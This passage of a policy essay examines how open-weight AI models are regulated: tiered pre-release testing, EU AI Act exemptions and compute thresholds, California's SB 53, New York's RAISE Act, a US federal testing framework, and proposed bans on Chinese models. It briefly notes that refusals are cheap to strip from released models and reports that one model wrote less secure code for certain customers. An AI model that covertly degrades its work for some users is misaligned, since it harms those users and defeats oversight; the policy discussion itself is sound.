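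Tse and colleagues would also base the amount of testing on how an open model compares with the best closed ones. A model that exceeds them would get the most intensive tests and an outside audit, one that matches them would get standard tests, and one well below them would get lighter checks. Since open models usually trail by several months, few would reach the strictest level. As closed models improved, a developer could give lighter checks to a model more dangerous than any it had released before. The red lines are meant to prevent this, but they work only if the lighter checks can detect that the model has crossed one.

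Tse and colleagues write that if a developer moves a model into the red zone after release, it falls to hosting sites, other companies and governments to respond. They describe methods for monitoring released models as underdeveloped, and say it is unsettled who should be responsible for the harm when somebody alters a model. A licence that forbids certain uses offers limited protection, because people often upload altered versions without the original restrictions.

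The framework is still better than releasing a model without precautions. But when Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, it decided for itself when the safety tests were good enough, and the framework gives outsiders no way to overrule such a decision.

### Europe, California and New York

The European Union's AI Act partially exempts open-source models. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on their models. Developers of open-source models don't have to do either, but they still have to publish a summary of their training data and adopt a copyright policy.

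The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10^25 calculations. A common estimate of that number is six times the number of weights the model uses for each token, times the number of training tokens. A model that uses 50 billion weights per token and is trained on 40 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^25, just over the threshold. Tse and colleagues note that developers of open models with systemic risk have to evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

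A model can also lose the exemption because of its licence. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that restrict use above a certain number of users or require a separate commercial agreement for some uses. Kimi K3's licence has such a condition, so Moonshot probably can't claim the exemption for K3 even if the model poses no systemic risk.

Someone who substantially modifies a general-purpose model can take on a developer's duties under the Act. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third as much computing power as the original training. This test makes sense for a company that turns an existing model into a much stronger one, but it does little about tampering. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of the original computing power, so the person who makes a model most dangerous may have no duties under these rules.

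The Act also lets the Commission order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. This is a serious power over a closed service, but no developer could recall an open-weight model.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers both open and closed models. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the European figure, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. The summary must describe how much outside evaluators were involved, but the law doesn't require the company to use any. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

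SB 53 addresses the problem of the moving baseline by using one that is nearly fixed. It excludes the risk from information that people could already find elsewhere, but other general AI models don't count as sources. A developer therefore can't dismiss a danger just because last year's model gave the same answers.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with similar disclosure duties and a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Legislators first passed a version that would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would have mattered most for open weights, because their release is permanent. After negotiations with the governor, the state settled on disclosure requirements instead.

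Incident reporting works less well for open models under any of these laws, because developers can't report misuse of private copies if they never hear about it.

### The federal testing framework

On 4 August 2026 White House officials briefed AI companies on their voluntary framework for testing new models. They didn't publish it, and press accounts differed on which open models it exempted. Ramkumar's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (2026) and Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that it exempted open models made by American companies. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported that Chinese open-weight models were exempt too.

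The best evidence of what the framework covers is in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which draws on several people briefed on the meetings. They said it covers only closed-source models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks. By that definition, every open model is exempt, wherever its developer is based. This is compatible with Ramkumar's report that only makers of closed American models would submit them for testing. The exemption may not last, since Mitchell reports that officials told companies at the same meeting that they were considering including open-weight models.

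Under this definition, every open-weight model is closed until its developer publishes the weights. The framework reportedly says that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. It is unclear, however, how officials would treat a powerful model in the month before its developer planned to publish the weights, which would be the best time to test it.

The practical case for exempting open-weight models applies to Chinese developers but not to American ones. Companies cooperate to stay on good terms with the American government, and a source told Axios that China doesn't care about that (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). A voluntary programme would therefore probably never have covered Kimi K3. American developers of open-weight models, such as Nvidia and OpenAI, do have reason to cooperate. The Straits Times notes that Amodei had asked for compulsory reviews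 of both open and closed models, but the programme is voluntary and exempts open ones.

The framework is also an example of outside testing from which outsiders learn very little. The tests of hacking ability are classified, and under the June executive order, officials will share results with developers only "as appropriate". Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, points out that a company may learn little about how the government judged its model and would struggle to challenge the decision to cover that model. In September the administration reached an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for documents about the framework, but it then declined to hand over key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

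Neil Chilson, who has argued against drug-style approval for AI, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the tests but none to hide how the programme works. That seems right. Drug companies know which products need approval and what evidence to send, but the AI framework doesn't make clear even what "state-of-the-art" means.

Federal policy was moving towards more disclosure by the end of 2026. In October Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to Reuters. In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that the new version would override only less strict state laws. Trahan's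 Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes, but the Democrats won both houses in November and will control them from January.

### Chinese models and the question of a ban

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They recommended banning Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure such as power and water, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. An October order had already banned DeepSeek from civilian federal agencies' systems.

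Open-weight models are popular because they are good and cheap. In August, they received 60% of the American traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and most of them were Chinese. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that American models cost up to 30 times as much per token. OpenRouter's figures leave out companies that run the models on their own machines, so nobody knows how widely the models are used.

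Uren finds the report's account of the security risks vague. The committees warned that ordinary tests might miss hidden problems in Chinese models, but he points out that the same is probably true of any AI system. The companies they investigated also seemed to be taking precautions. DoorDash, the delivery company, said it treats model output as untrusted and checks the model's files for tampering. CrowdStrike's finding that R1 wrote less secure code for certain customers gives the committees' warning some support.

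A ban on government use would be fairly easy to enforce, because agencies control their own computers and can put conditions in contracts. A general ban would be much harder to enforce, because the models are free to download. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an outright ban could also conflict with the constitutional protection of speech, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. He and Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security suggest publishing the flaws testers find in the models and discouraging government contractors from using them. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that bans also invite retaliation and weaken the incentive to innovate.

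A ban could still reduce use even if it didn't reach every copy, because large businesses would mostly obey it. Some are already reacting to political pressure. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that the coding company Cursor, which built its own model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". But people who intend harm would be among the most likely to keep using a banned model, since they are the least concerned about the law. A ban therefore makes more sense as protection against espionage and dependence on China than against misuse.

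The committees also want the government to support American alternatives with public computing power, shared facilities for testing models, and lawful access to leading American models for training. This would suit Huang, and better testing facilities would be useful to everyone. The support would also produce stronger American open-weight models, which the August framework exempts from testing before release. If Congress funds the initiative, it could require developers who take the money to test their models before release, without having to regulate other developers.

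China could restrict the supply of open-weight models before the United States does. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that in July the Chinese government was apparently considering export restrictions on AI technology, including open-weight models. Under such restrictions, American companies that had already downloaded Kimi K3 could keep running it, but they would have to get newer models elsewhere.
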